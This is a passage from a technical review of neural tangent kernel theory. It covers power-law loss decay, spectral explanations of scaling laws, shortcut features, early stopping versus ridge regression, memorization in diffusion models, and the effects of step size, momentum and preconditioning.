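L(t) = ½ Σ_k Ck^(-μ) exp(-2Λk^(-ν)t).

At time t, the exponential factor is close to zero for small k and close to one for large k. The change happens where the exponent is about -1, at

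k*(t) = (2Λt)^(1/ν).

Training has fitted the directions well before k* and barely touched those well after it. The loss is thus roughly half the sum of Ck^(-μ) beyond k*, which is proportional to k*^(-(μ-1)). Substituting for k* gives

L(t) ∝ t^(-(μ-1)/ν).

To find the constant, replace the sum with an integral over k and substitute s = 2Λtk^(-ν). The result is

L(t) ≈ (C/2ν) Γ((μ-1)/ν) (2Λt)^(-(μ-1)/ν),

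where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Velikanov and Yarotsky state an equivalent formula that uses the sum of all the squared components beyond k in place of the individual ones. Their version still works when the components jump up and down, provided the sums follow a power law.

The error in each direction still decays exponentially, but the total loss follows a power law because slower directions always remain after the faster ones have been fitted. With ν = μ = 2, the exponent is ½, so reducing the loss tenfold requires increasing the training time a hundredfold. In the notation of the section on eigen-directions, the relative rate of decrease is 2λ̄ = (μ-1)/(νt), so the mean eigenvalue of the remaining error falls as 1/t. The loss curve is a straight line on a log-log plot and never settles into exponential decay at a single rate.

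On a finite training set, once t is well past 1/λ_min, only the slowest direction remains and the loss falls exponentially, as exp(-2λ_min t). The power law also depends on the labels. Random labels have components of equal average size along every direction, so μ = 0 and the loss is roughly proportional to n - k*(t). It stays close to its starting value until k* is a sizable fraction of n.

The order of the components matters as much as their sizes, because the derivation lists them by eigenvalue, not by importance. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model that learns directions completely, one at a time, and may skip an important one for a long time. If the squared coefficients fall as j^(-1.6) in order of importance, and the unbroken run of learned directions, starting from the most important, grows only as the fourth root of the number learned, the exponent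 of the loss can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40. A target's coefficients alone therefore do not determine the slope of the loss curve.

### Exponents from the dimension and the target

Velikanov and Yarotsky derive both power laws instead of assuming them. They consider a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, trained on so much data that a smooth density describes it. For this network's kernel, ν = 1 + 1/d. If the target jumps at a boundary, like a class label that is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then μ - 1 = 1/d and the loss falls as t^(-1/(d+1)). If the initial error resembles the output of a random wide ReLU network, which is much smoother, then μ - 1 = 3/d and the loss falls as t^(-3/(d+1)).

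| Input dimension | Exponent, target with a jump | Extra time for a tenfold lower loss | Exponent, smoother target | Extra time for a tenfold lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1,000 times | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 1/5 | 100,000 times | 3/5 | 46 times |

They checked these cases with networks of width 3,000 on 10,000 points drawn from mixtures of eight Gaussian distributions in two and four dimensions. The measured eigenvalues, target components and losses followed the predicted lines. As the theory predicts, networks with two and three hidden layers had the same exponents as networks with one, although the theory gives the height of the line only for one hidden layer. The exponents also held for a network scaled so that its kernel changes substantially during training. The calculation applies to that network near the end of training, when it is close to a perfect fit and its equation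 is approximately linear again.

Real images do not fit the assumptions. For images with 784 pixels, the formula for a target with a jump gives an exponent of about 0.001, so the loss would barely fall during training. Velikanov and Yarotsky argue that images occupy a small, effectively low-dimensional part of pixel space. On MNIST they fitted ν ≈ 1.35 and μ - 1 ≈ 0.33, which predict a loss exponent of 0.33/1.35 ≈ 0.24. The measured exponent was about 0.26. This supports the step from spectrum to loss curve, but ν and μ were themselves measured rather than derived. Taken literally, ν = 1.35 would correspond to inputs of about three dimensions, though Velikanov and Yarotsky do not propose this interpretation.

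### Spectral theories of scaling laws

The loss of a large language model falls roughly as a power of its size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, and several papers from 2026 derive similar laws from a kernel's spectrum.

In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) study a linear model with N features trained on P examples. The variance of feature i falls as i^(-(1+α)), and the target depends on all the features with weights of similar size. Direction i then has a rate proportional to P·i^(-(1+α)) and contributes to the error on new examples in proportion to i^(-(1+α)). In the notation above, μ = ν = 1 + α, so the error falls as (Pt)^(-α/(1+α)). Their simulations use α = ½, which gives (Pt)^(-1/3). The predicted slopes agreed well with the simulations,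 but with 1,000 features the correction for finite N was too large to ignore.

The simple law also slightly overestimates how fast the network learns, because it replaces the sampled kernel with its average. Kramp and colleagues show that fluctuations around that average slow learning, and that slowly learned features slow the learning of all the others. This is consistent with the independence of the eigen-directions of K, because the features are eigen-directions of the underlying operator, which differ from those of K on a finite sample.

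*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) contains a formula for this difference. The fraction of the error along the operator's k-th direction that remains after unlimited training on P examples is about 1/(1 + (P/k)^ν). With ν = 1.5, this is 3% for k = P/10, half for k = P and 97% for k = 10P. P examples are therefore too few to learn directions far beyond rank P, however long training lasts. The resulting loss is approximately a sum of power laws, the same form as the "Chinchilla" formula that researchers fit to language models.

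These theories assume a power-law spectrum but don't explain where it comes from. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) traces it to the data. If the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall as j^(-α), the spectrum of the features produced by a random layer has the same exponent. In Velikanov and Yarotsky's setting, the exponent comes instead from the dimension and the kink in the kernel. The two results concern different limits, and neither identifies the source of the exponent in a trained language model.

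A loss curve can follow a power law without a power-law spectrum. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a single layer with softmax and cross-entropy, the standard output function and loss for language models. To match a sharply peaked distribution, the network has to keep increasing the scale β of its outputs. The loss is proportional to 1/β and the gradient to 1/β², so β grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(-1/3), with no power law in the data. They also report one-third scaling in Pythia, a family of open language models. The same exponent follows from α = ½ in the theory of Kramp and colleagues and from a target with a jump in two dimensions. A fitted slope of 1/3 therefore could have at least three explanations, and distinguishing them requires measuring the spectrum and the target's components as well as the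 loss.

### Changing the spectrum to fit fine detail

Spectral bias is a practical problem when fine detail matters. One example is a network that stores a single image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to a color. Sharp edges consist largely of high frequencies, so they appear late in training.

Ou and Zhuang (2025), in *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations*, analyze such networks through the variance of the kernel's eigenvalues. If all the diagonal entries of K are equal, this variance is

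(1/n) Σ_{i≠j} K_ij².

For the eight points without biases, both the eigenvalues and the matrix entries give 0.156. The formula shows why making pixels look less alike to the network can help. One method is positional encoding, which replaces the coordinates with sines and cosines of many frequencies. Another multiplies the hidden units by factors that depend on the position. Ou and Zhuang derive the effect of both methods on a two-layer model. They also report that normalization and position-dependent factors lowered the measured variance and sped up training in medical scan reconstruction and image sharpening.

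Variance is an imperfect measure of conditioning because it depends on the scale of K. Dividing K by 10 divides the variance by 100 but leaves the condition number unchanged and makes training ten times slower at the same learning rate. Their argument for normalizing the hidden layer relies on this kind of rescaling, since they say that normalization leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. Rescaling alone cannot reduce spectral bias. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean eigenvalue would remove the dependence on scale.

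A simpler change is to start with larger weights. In *Fast Training of Sinusoidal Neural Fields via Scaling Initialization*, Yeom, Lee and Lee (2024) use networks whose hidden units compute sines, and multiply the initial weights of every layer except the last by a constant. This made training up to ten times faster. Their theory shows that larger weights raise the frequencies of the functions available at the start and strengthen the higher harmonics. A separate experiment confirmed that most of the gain comes from the new starting function, and less from larger gradients in the early layers. As the constant grew, the networks fitted the given pixels faster but eventually became worse at filling in the pixels between them. The extreme case where K is a multiple of the identity matrix shows why. The network would fit every pattern equally fast, but training on one pixel would not change its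 output at any other training pixel.

A physics-informed network represents the solution u of a differential equation, and its loss penalizes violations of the equation at chosen points along with errors in the boundary and initial conditions. *GAC-PINN* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2026) attributes oscillations near shocks and other steep changes to the decay of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, and adds Fourier features, a form of positional encoding, to counter the decay. The equation it cites describes a network fitted to known values of u. But the main part of a physics-informed loss involves derivatives of u, so the relevant kernel consists of dot products between the gradients of those derivatives. On a circle, an equation that prescribes the second derivative multiplies the eigenvalue at frequency k by k⁴. This factor favors high frequencies and outweighs the original decay unless the eigenvalues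 of the kernel for u fall at least as fast as k^(-4).

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the solutions. The relative error was about 0.017% for the Burgers equation, a simple model of shock waves, and 0.18% for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes moving boundaries between phases. Both errors were lower than those of the methods they compared against. Their framework also moves training points toward steep regions and builds the boundary conditions into the network, so we can't tell from these errors how much the altered spectrum contributed.

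### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

On unevenly distributed data, the leading patterns can be features that many examples share, rather than the smoothest patterns. Some of these features may predict the label only in the training set. In Waterbirds, a standard data set for studying such shortcuts, 95% of water birds appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land, so a network can do well in training by using the background.

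*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the effect for a linear network, whose kernel is the dot product of the inputs. The data form Gaussian clusters with shares π_k, centers μ_k and variances σ_k². If the centers are perpendicular and have length one, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is π_k plus the average variance. With shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the large cluster seven times as fast as that of the small one.

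Some of the advantage remains after training. The best linear fit to labels of ±1 gives direction k a weight of size π_k/(π_k + σ²), where σ² is the average variance. In this example the weights are 0.90 and 0.33. With an average variance of 0.01 they would be 0.99 and 0.83, so most of the imbalance comes from the variance within the clusters. Lim and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can persist even without cross-entropy training's tendency to maximize the margin between classes, which earlier work had blamed for them.

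For nonlinear networks, the evidence is a measurement they call availability:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F),

where g is a vector of labels and ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the outputs start at zero, gᵀKg/‖g‖² is half the initial relative rate at which the loss on those labels falls, so availability is essentially a normalized initial speed. On 500 training images, a pretrained ResNet-18 had higher availability for shortcut labels than for the true ones, both on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color is correlated with gender. Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions on test images, however, so some alignment with its kernel was to be expected.

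In a more controlled experiment, researchers varied the shortcut directly by adding a small patch to the corner of 95% of the MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of the digits from 5 to 9, then enlarging it from one pixel to a seven-by-seven-pixel square. The availability of the patch label in a two-layer ReLU network increased with the patch's size. Availability can miss a shortcut if a stronger one already dominates the true labels.

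## Predictions on new inputs and the effect of stopping early

As the first section showed, the output at any input x changes at the rate -k(x)ᵀr(t), where k(x) is the vector of kernel values K(x, x_1), ..., K(x, x_n) between x and the training inputs. Substituting the exact solution for r(t) and integrating from 0 to t gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) - k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I - exp(-Kt)) r(0).

If K is singular, the integral M(t) from the section on the exact solution replaces K⁻¹(I - exp(-Kt)), as it did in the formula for the path of the parameters.

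The formula is easier to read one eigen-direction at a time. Define the function φ_i(x) = k(x)ᵀv_i/λ_i. At training input x_j, k(x_j) is row j of K, so φ_i(x_j) is entry j of v_i. The function φ_i therefore extends the pattern v_i from the training points to all inputs, and

f_t(x) = f_0(x) - Σ_i (1 - exp(-λ_i t)) (v_iᵀr(0)) φ_i(x).

Outputs on new inputs can settle at different speeds. In the two-example linear model, with training inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 1 and 0, the output at (1, 1, 1) is ⅔(1 - e^(-3t)), because k(x) = (2, 2) lies along the fast direction. At (1, 0, -1) the output is 1 - e^(-t), which depends only on the slow direction. At (1, -1, 1) the output stays at 0 because both kernel values are zero.

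### The end of training

As t grows, the output approaches

f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f_0(x) - k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u(0)].

The first term is kernel regression without regularization. It is a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_j), with weights chosen so that the sum passes exactly through the targets. The bracketed term is what remains of the random initial function after training. It equals the initial function minus the kernel interpolation of its values at the training inputs, so it is zero at those inputs but generally not elsewhere. If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, the bracketed term vanishes.

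Fitting the targets exactly can produce large outputs at new inputs. Because ‖Jᵀv_i‖² = λ_i, the size of φ_i(x) can be as large as sqrt(K(x, x)/λ_i), which is large when λ_i is small. If the true values at the earlier, nearly identical inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are both 1 but the second is recorded as 0, the fully trained parameters are (1, -10), so the output at the new input (0, 1) is -10 instead of 0. Stopping at t = 10 gives an output there of only about -0.46, because the small eigenvalue is about 0.005 and training has fitted just 5% of the slow direction. In general, by time t, a vector of target errors ε can shift the output at x by at most 0.64 sqrt(t K(x, x)) ‖ε‖, however small the eigenvalues are.

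### The distribution over initializations

Two networks with the same architecture and training data end up with different outputs if their initial weights differ. Lee and colleagues describe the whole distribution of these outputs in the infinite-width limit, where the initial outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance of the initial outputs, C(x, x′), is the average of f_0(x)f_0(x′) over random initial weights. It is also a kernel, but it differs from the tangent kernel K, which describes how correcting the output at one input changes the outputs at others.

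Let a_t = (I - exp(-Kt)) K⁻¹ k(x). The formula for a new input becomes

f_t(x) = a_tᵀy + f_0(x) - a_tᵀu(0).

The only random quantities on the right are Gaussian and enter linearly, so f_t(x) is Gaussian at every time t. Its mean is a_tᵀy, and its variance is

C(x, x) - 2a_tᵀc(x) + a_tᵀC a_t,

where c(x) holds the covariances between x and the training inputs and C without arguments is their covariance matrix. Averaging many trained networks thus removes the leftover term and keeps the kernel regression.

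A Bayesian would treat the distribution of initial functions as a prior and condition it on the targets. Without observation noise, the result is a Gaussian with mean c(x)ᵀC⁻¹y and variance C(x, x) - c(x)ᵀC⁻¹c(x). Training to the end gives the same Gaussian if K is a multiple of C, because K⁻¹k(x) then equals C⁻¹c(x). Lee and colleagues identify two such cases: a network in which only the last layer trains, and a network with no biases whose activation function is the identity.

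In general the two kernels differ and the trained networks are not samples from a posterior. Their mean is the posterior mean for a prior with covariance K, but their spread comes from initial functions with covariance C. They are also at least as spread out as the posterior for prior C. Completing the square shows that their variance exceeds the posterior variance by

(a_t - C⁻¹c(x))ᵀ C (a_t - C⁻¹c(x)),

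which is never negative.

Lee and colleagues checked the predictions by training 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples. They measured the outputs along a line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean and variance of the outputs across the networks followed the formulas throughout training. The final distribution resembled the exact Bayesian posterior but differed noticeably from it.

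### Stopping as a filter

Jacot and colleagues already saw a reason to stop early in the order in which training fits the eigen-directions. If the leading directions carry most of the signal and the others mostly noise, stopping keeps the first and leaves out much of the second. For a network that starts at zero, the outputs on the training points at time t are

u(t) = Σ_i (1 - exp(-λ_i t)) (v_iᵀy) v_i.

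Stopping at time t therefore keeps the fraction 1 - exp(-λ_i t) of the targets' component along v_i. Ridge regression keeps the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + 1/t) if its penalty has weight 1/t relative to the squared error. Ali and colleagues compare the two methods by pairing stopping time t with penalty weight 1/t.

| λ_i t | Fraction fitted by stopping at t | Fraction fitted by ridge with penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
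| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

The filters nearly agree on slow directions. On fast ones, gradient flow leaves almost nothing unfitted, while ridge still leaves out 9% at λ_i t = 10. Gradient flow always fits at least as much as ridge, and never more than about 1.30 times as much. The stopped solution is in fact the exact minimizer of a ridge-like problem in which each direction has its own penalty,

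q_i = λ_i/(exp(λ_i t) - 1).

This penalty is close to 1/t when λ_i t is small and vanishes exponentially when λ_i t is large.

Ali and colleagues use the comparison of filters to compare errors, assuming that the targets come from a linear model plus independent noise. Gradient flow underfits the signal less than ridge does, and noise adds at most 1.30² ≈ 1.69 times as much variance to its estimates as to ridge's. Its expected squared error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every t, whatever the true parameters are. This bound holds for the error in the parameters and for predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, they prove it only on average over true parameters drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction.

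If both methods use their best settings, the bound on the ratio of their average errors falls to 1.22. The actual ratio can be much closer to 1. With 500 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features, it was at most 1.2164 along the whole path and 1.0036 at the two minima.

### The best time to stop

Consider one eigen-direction with eigenvalue λ. Let the true signal have size s along it, and let the targets contain s plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². The initial output is zero. If training fits a fraction g of the target component, the expected squared distance from the true signal is

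(1 - g)²s² + g²σ².

The first term is signal that training has not yet fitted, and the second is noise that it has. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives g = s²/(s² + σ²). Since g = 1 - exp(-λt), the best stopping time is

t = ln(1 + s²/σ²)/λ.

When the signal and noise in a direction are equal in size, the best time to stop training is 0.69/λ, which is one half-life. When the squared signal s² is a hundred times the squared noise σ², the best time is 4.6/λ. The best time ranges from zero, when there is no signal, to infinity, when there is no noise. Stopping at the best time gives an expected error of s²σ²/(s² + σ²), compared with σ² at the end of training, so stopping early reduces the error only slightly where the signal is much stronger than the noise.

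However, training stops at the same time in every direction. One stopping time t is best for every direction only if s_i² = σ²(exp(λ_i t) - 1) for all i, and there is no reason to expect a real target to satisfy this condition. The corresponding condition for ridge regression is that s_i² is proportional to λ_i, which holds on average when the true parameters have no preferred direction, so no stopping time can beat the best ridge penalty on average in that setting. Ali and colleagues found it difficult to derive the stopping time that minimizes the total error.

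Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the signal equals the noise in both. Their best stopping times are 0.69 and 69. In units of σ², the total expected error starts at 2, falls to about 1.49 at t = 0.7, rises to 1.89 around t = 5 and falls again to 1.5 at t = 69. Stopping each direction at its own best time would give an error of 1. Because the error curve has two minima, stopping as soon as the held-out error begins to rise may miss a later improvement.

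### How much harm a full fit does

These calculations measure error at the training inputs, where a full fit always keeps all the noise. How much this noise increases the error at new inputs depends on the dimension. For wide ReLU networks trained on noisy data of fixed dimension d, Li and colleagues prove that stopping at a suitable time makes the error shrink at the best rate any method can achieve as n grows, while networks trained until they overfit generalize poorly. For targets in the kernel's own function space, the best rate for the squared error is n^(-(d+1)/(2d+1)), which is n^(-2/3) in one dimension.

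In high dimension, the kernel can supply its own regularization. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, review the case in which d grows in proportion to n and the kernel depends only on dot products between inputs. Different inputs are then nearly at right angles, and for a suitably normalized kernel

K ≈ XᵀX/d + γI,

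where the columns of X are the inputs and γ comes from the nonlinear part of the kernel. At a new input, k(x) ≈ Xᵀx/d, with no matching term. Substituting both into k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y gives linear ridge regression with penalty γ, even though the model fits every target exactly. The fitted function consists of a smooth linear part and a narrow spike at each training input. The spikes absorb the noise, and a typical new input is too far from all of them to notice the difference. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Its price is that with n proportional to d, such a kernel can learn only the linear part of the target.

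### Learning and memorizing in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, a network receives real images with added noise and learns to predict the noise by minimizing a squared error. The ideal prediction is proportional to the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of noisy images. But with a finite training set, the score that minimizes the loss is that of the noisy training images, and a model that learned it exactly would generate only copies of the training images. Fitting the training objective completely is therefore harmful even if the images contain no errors. The model should not learn one part of the target, the difference between the score of the training set and the score of the whole distribution.

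Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when image quality peaks and when copying begins. They trained U-Nets, a standard type of image network, with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale faces from CelebA. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of training images, n. Copies appeared only after about 300n steps, or 300,000 for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. By these figures, copying starts before quality peaks if there are fewer than about 330 images.

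Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that the training time at which memorization begins also grows in proportion to n in much larger models. Their image models had about 500 million parameters and trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. When training on 16,384 images was stopped at the onset of memorization, the model produced no copies. Its Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 5.4, the lowest value during training. Two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise until memorization began, and then their images diverged. The onset also grew in proportion to n in a model that generates text.

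Seeing each example less often is not the only reason larger training sets delay copying. Both groups used the whole training set at every step, so that every model had seen each example equally often after a given number of steps, and the memorization time still grew in proportion to n.

One explanation comes from the kernel spectrum. These papers average the loss over examples, so the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ_i shrinks at the rate λ_i/n. For a pattern shared by the whole distribution, λ_i grows in proportion to n and the rate stays constant, whereas for a pattern confined to inputs near one training image, λ_i does not grow with n and the rate falls as 1/n. Under the summed loss used elsewhere in this reference, shared patterns are learned faster as n grows and memorization takes a constant time, but the ratio between the two times is the same as under the averaged loss.

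Favero and colleagues make this precise for noise levels σ much smaller than the distance between training images. Near each image, the score of the training set points toward that image from all sides. They construct a local pattern like this and show that the average of the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by the pattern's squared components along the eigenvectors, is proportional to σ^ν/n. The factor 1/n is the weight of one example in the averaged loss. The factor σ^ν arises because the pattern changes sign across the training image, which cancels the constant part of the kernel and leaves only its change over a distance σ. The exponent ν is 1 for the ReLU tangent kernel and 2 for smoother kernels, as it was for the eigenvalue of two close inputs.

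This gives a memorization time of at least order n/σ^ν. The argument bounds only the slowest component of the pattern, but because eigenvalues are never negative, at most a tenth of the pattern's squared length can lie in directions the network learns more than ten times faster than the average. Networks with one hidden layer in the lazy regime followed the predicted scaling with both n and σ. The scaling also held in networks initialized so that their kernels would change.

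Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) study the kernel matrix itself in *First Learn, Then Memorize*. They give each of n images m noisy versions, so the matrix has nm rows. The prediction formula is the one at the start of this section, with time rescaled. If n grows in proportion to the dimension d, the relevant eigenvalues form two groups. Those of order nm/d belong to directions of variation in the data. Those of order m belong to patterns that distinguish the noisy versions of one image from each other, and they exist only if m is greater than 1. In the paper's time units, the model learns the directions of variation in a time of order 1 and the patterns that distinguish noisy versions in a time of order n/d.

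They tested the connection on CelebA by keeping only the r leading eigenvectors of a convolutional network's kernel matrix. This approximates stopping training early, with a larger r corresponding to a later stopping time. Good images appeared at roughly the same r for every n, while copying began at an r proportional to n. They also trained a U-Net whose kernel changed during training. With 256 training images, the two groups of eigenvalues persisted while the share of generated images that were copies rose from 0 to 0.86. A penalty chosen to suppress the second group kept this share at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.5 without it, and did not worsen the test loss. The penalty's effect is stronger evidence for the connection than the matching time scales, although it comes from one small training set.

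The kernel theory is less clear about when a model starts generating copies of its training images. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues train on all possible noisy versions of the images at once, again with n proportional to d, and find three phases instead of two. The error on new data is lowest at a training time of order d. After a time that grows as a higher power of d, the training loss is close to zero, but the model still doesn't generate copies. It has added a narrow correction around each training image, and elsewhere its output no longer reflects the covariance of the data and is computed as if the input were pure noise. Copying begins only after a time that grows faster than any power of d.

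Overfitting the objective and copying the data are thus separate events. In Urfin and colleagues' analysis, overfitting starts at a time of order n/d, and they acknowledge that full memorization in their setting would require n to grow faster than any power of d. Bonnaire and colleagues also observed a consistent delay between overfitting and copying in their U-Nets, but both times were proportional to n. Copying might happen so much sooner in practice because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, or because a U-Net's kernel changes during training.

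Early stopping also cannot make up for too little training data. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial grammar that takes about 4,096 examples to learn. With 16,384 strings, the model produced mostly valid new strings before it began to copy its training strings. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying, so no stopping time gave strings that were both valid and new.

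## Finite step sizes, momentum and preconditioning

Actual training takes steps of some finite size η. As the section on the exact solution noted, k such steps turn the initial residual of a linearized model into

r_k = (I - ηK)^k r_0.

The matrix I - ηK has the same eigenvectors as K, so the components along them still evolve independently. Each step multiplies the component along v_i by 1 - ηλ_i, whereas gradient flow over the same time η would multiply it by exp(-ηλ_i). The two factors are nearly equal when ηλ_i is small.

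For larger steps they differ in kind. If ηλ_i is exactly 1, the component disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots, so the component changes sign every time but still shrinks. Above 2 it grows without limit. Training is therefore stable only if

η < 2/λ_max.

In exact arithmetic, a larger step would be harmless if the residual had no component along the leading directions. In practice, rounding gives the residual a small component in every direction, and the components along unstable directions grow with each step.

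The largest eigenvalue of K limits the step size η, and the smallest then determines how many steps training takes. Shrinking the slowest component to 1% takes about 4.6/(ηλ_min) steps, which is at least about 2.3κ when κ is large. Multiplying K by a constant changes the best η but not this lower bound.

### The best constant step

The slowest component to shrink is the one with the largest |1 - ηλ_i|, which always belongs to λ_min or λ_max. Increasing η speeds up the λ_min direction, but beyond 1/λ_max it slows down the λ_max direction. The best compromise makes the two factors equal in size, 1 - ηλ_min = ηλ_max - 1, which gives

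η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max) and a factor of (κ - 1)/(κ + 1) per step.

The two inputs 10° apart from the section on eigen-directions have eigenvalues of 0.965 and 0.035, so κ ≈ 27.6.

| Step size η | Factor, slow direction | Factor, fast direction | Steps until both are below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.903 | 1,316 |
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.930 | -0.930 | 64 |
| 2.07 | 0.928 | -0.998 | about 1,960 |
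| 2.1 | 0.927 | -1.027 | never |

The best step size, 2, is only 3.5% below the stability limit of about 2.07. With labels 1 and 0 and outputs that start at 0, the residual at this step size goes from (-1, 0) to (0, 0.93) to (-0.865, 0). Each step fits one example exactly and leaves the other with an error 93% as large and of the opposite sign.

### Three conditions on the step size

Papers on this subject use three different conditions on η. The first is the exact stability limit for a fixed kernel, 2/λ_max.

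Lee and colleagues instead require η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max) in their theorem that a wide network stays close to its linearized model. This threshold equals the best constant step size, and it is at least half the stability limit and almost equal to that limit when κ is large. The direction with eigenvalue λ_min converges slowest for any step size below the threshold. They prove that the residual shrinks at least as fast as (1 - ηλ_min/3)^k, where the 3 allows for the kernel to differ from its limit.

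The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, as Arora and colleagues restate it, requires steps of order λ_min/n². A crude estimate shows where such a condition can come from. One step changes the squared error by

-2η rᵀKr + η²‖Kr‖².

For the two-layer kernel, rᵀKr is at least λ_min‖r‖² and ‖Kr‖ is at most n‖r‖, so the error must fall if η < 2λ_min/n². This estimate combines the smallest possible gain with the largest possible overshoot, although no single direction has both. With 10,000 unit inputs the eigenvalues add up to 5,000, so the stability limit is at least 0.0004, while λ_min/n² is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹. Arora and colleagues used 0.001 in the experiments described earlier. The theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence but not useful for choosing a learning rate.

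### Momentum

Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction β of the previous parameter change to each new one. For a linearized model, the component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ then obeys

c_(k+1) = (1 + β - ηλ)c_k - βc_(k-1).

Its solutions combine powers of the two roots of z² - (1 + β - ηλ)z + β = 0. The product of the roots is β, so when they are complex both have size √β. This happens whenever ηλ lies between (1 - √β)² and (1 + √β)², and every direction in that range shrinks at the same long-run rate, √β per step. Placing λ_min and λ_max at the two ends of the range gives the best rate:

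√β = (√κ - 1)/(√κ + 1), with η = 4/(√λ_min + √λ_max)².

The number of steps now grows with √κ instead of κ. For κ = 10,000, reaching 1% takes about 230 steps instead of 23,000, ignoring transients.

The square root has a physical explanation. In the limit of small steps, Lee and colleagues obtain a second-order equation in which each component behaves like a damped spring with stiffness λ. The natural frequency of such a spring is √λ, so the time scales of the fastest and slowest components differ by a factor of √κ.

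In the two-input example, the best values are β ≈ 0.46 and η ≈ 2.93, which give a convergence factor of 0.68 per step. That factor suggests the error will fall to 1% of its initial value in 12 steps, but transients matter when training is this short. Starting from zero velocity, the slow component takes 17 steps and the fast one takes 22, with the fast component's error first doubling. Even so, 22 steps is about a third of the 64 that plain gradient descent needs.

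Momentum also raises the stability limit to 2(1 + β)/λ_max. The common choice β = 0.9 is optimal for κ ≈ 1,440. For much slower directions, it is roughly equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by ten.

### Preconditioning changes the kernel

A preconditioner is a p-by-p matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step. The parameters then move by -ηPJᵀr, and the residual becomes (I - ηJPJᵀ)r. If P is fixed, symmetric and positive definite, everything derived so far still applies with JPJᵀ as the kernel matrix.

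Even a separate learning rate for each parameter can greatly reduce κ. The linear model with nearly identical inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) has κ ≈ 402. If the second parameter's learning rate is 100 times the first's, the kernel matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and κ falls to 6.9.

Preconditioning can also change which solution training reaches. In the two-example linear model from the first section, plain gradient descent ends at (2/3, 1/3, -1/3), as gradient flow does. If the first parameter's learning rate is 100 times that of the others, training ends at about (0.995, 0.005, -0.005), close to the sparse fit (1, 0, 0). Changing the overall step size or adding momentum would not change the solution in this way, because every update would still be a combination of the training gradients.

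The Gauss–Newton method equalizes all the rates. At each step it replaces the model by its linearization around the current parameters and solves that problem exactly. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, write the update with the kernel matrix,

θ_(k+1) = θ_k - JᵀK⁻¹r,

which needs the inverse of an n-by-n matrix rather than a p-by-p one. For a linearized model the new residual is r - JJᵀK⁻¹r = 0, so one step fits everything, and it reaches the same shortest parameter change as gradient flow.

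A nonlinear model needs several steps. For the two-weight network abx, again starting at a = b = 1, the size of the error falls in three steps from 1 to 0.25, then 0.0069, then 0.000006. Each error is roughly proportional to the square of the one before, which is called quadratic convergence. Cai and colleagues prove quadratic convergence for sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained on all the data at once, but only exponential convergence for training on small random batches. They report that the small-batch version trained ordinary networks, such as a 32-layer ResNet, faster than stochastic gradient descent on two regression tasks.

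One variant replaces K⁻¹ by (K + αI)⁻¹, which gives direction i the rate λ_i/(λ_i + α). The network then learns directions with eigenvalues well above α at nearly equal rates, and those with eigenvalues well below α slowly. This difference matters when the data are noisy, because if all the rates are equal, early stopping shrinks every component of the targets by the same fraction and cannot keep the leading directions while leaving out the others.

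### Adaptive optimizers and mini-batches

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This acts as a diagonal preconditioner P_k that changes during training. The matrix JP_kJᵀ therefore changes even if J is constant, and the solution is a product of different matrices instead of a power of one matrix. In general, there is no fixed set of eigen-directions along which the error decays independently.

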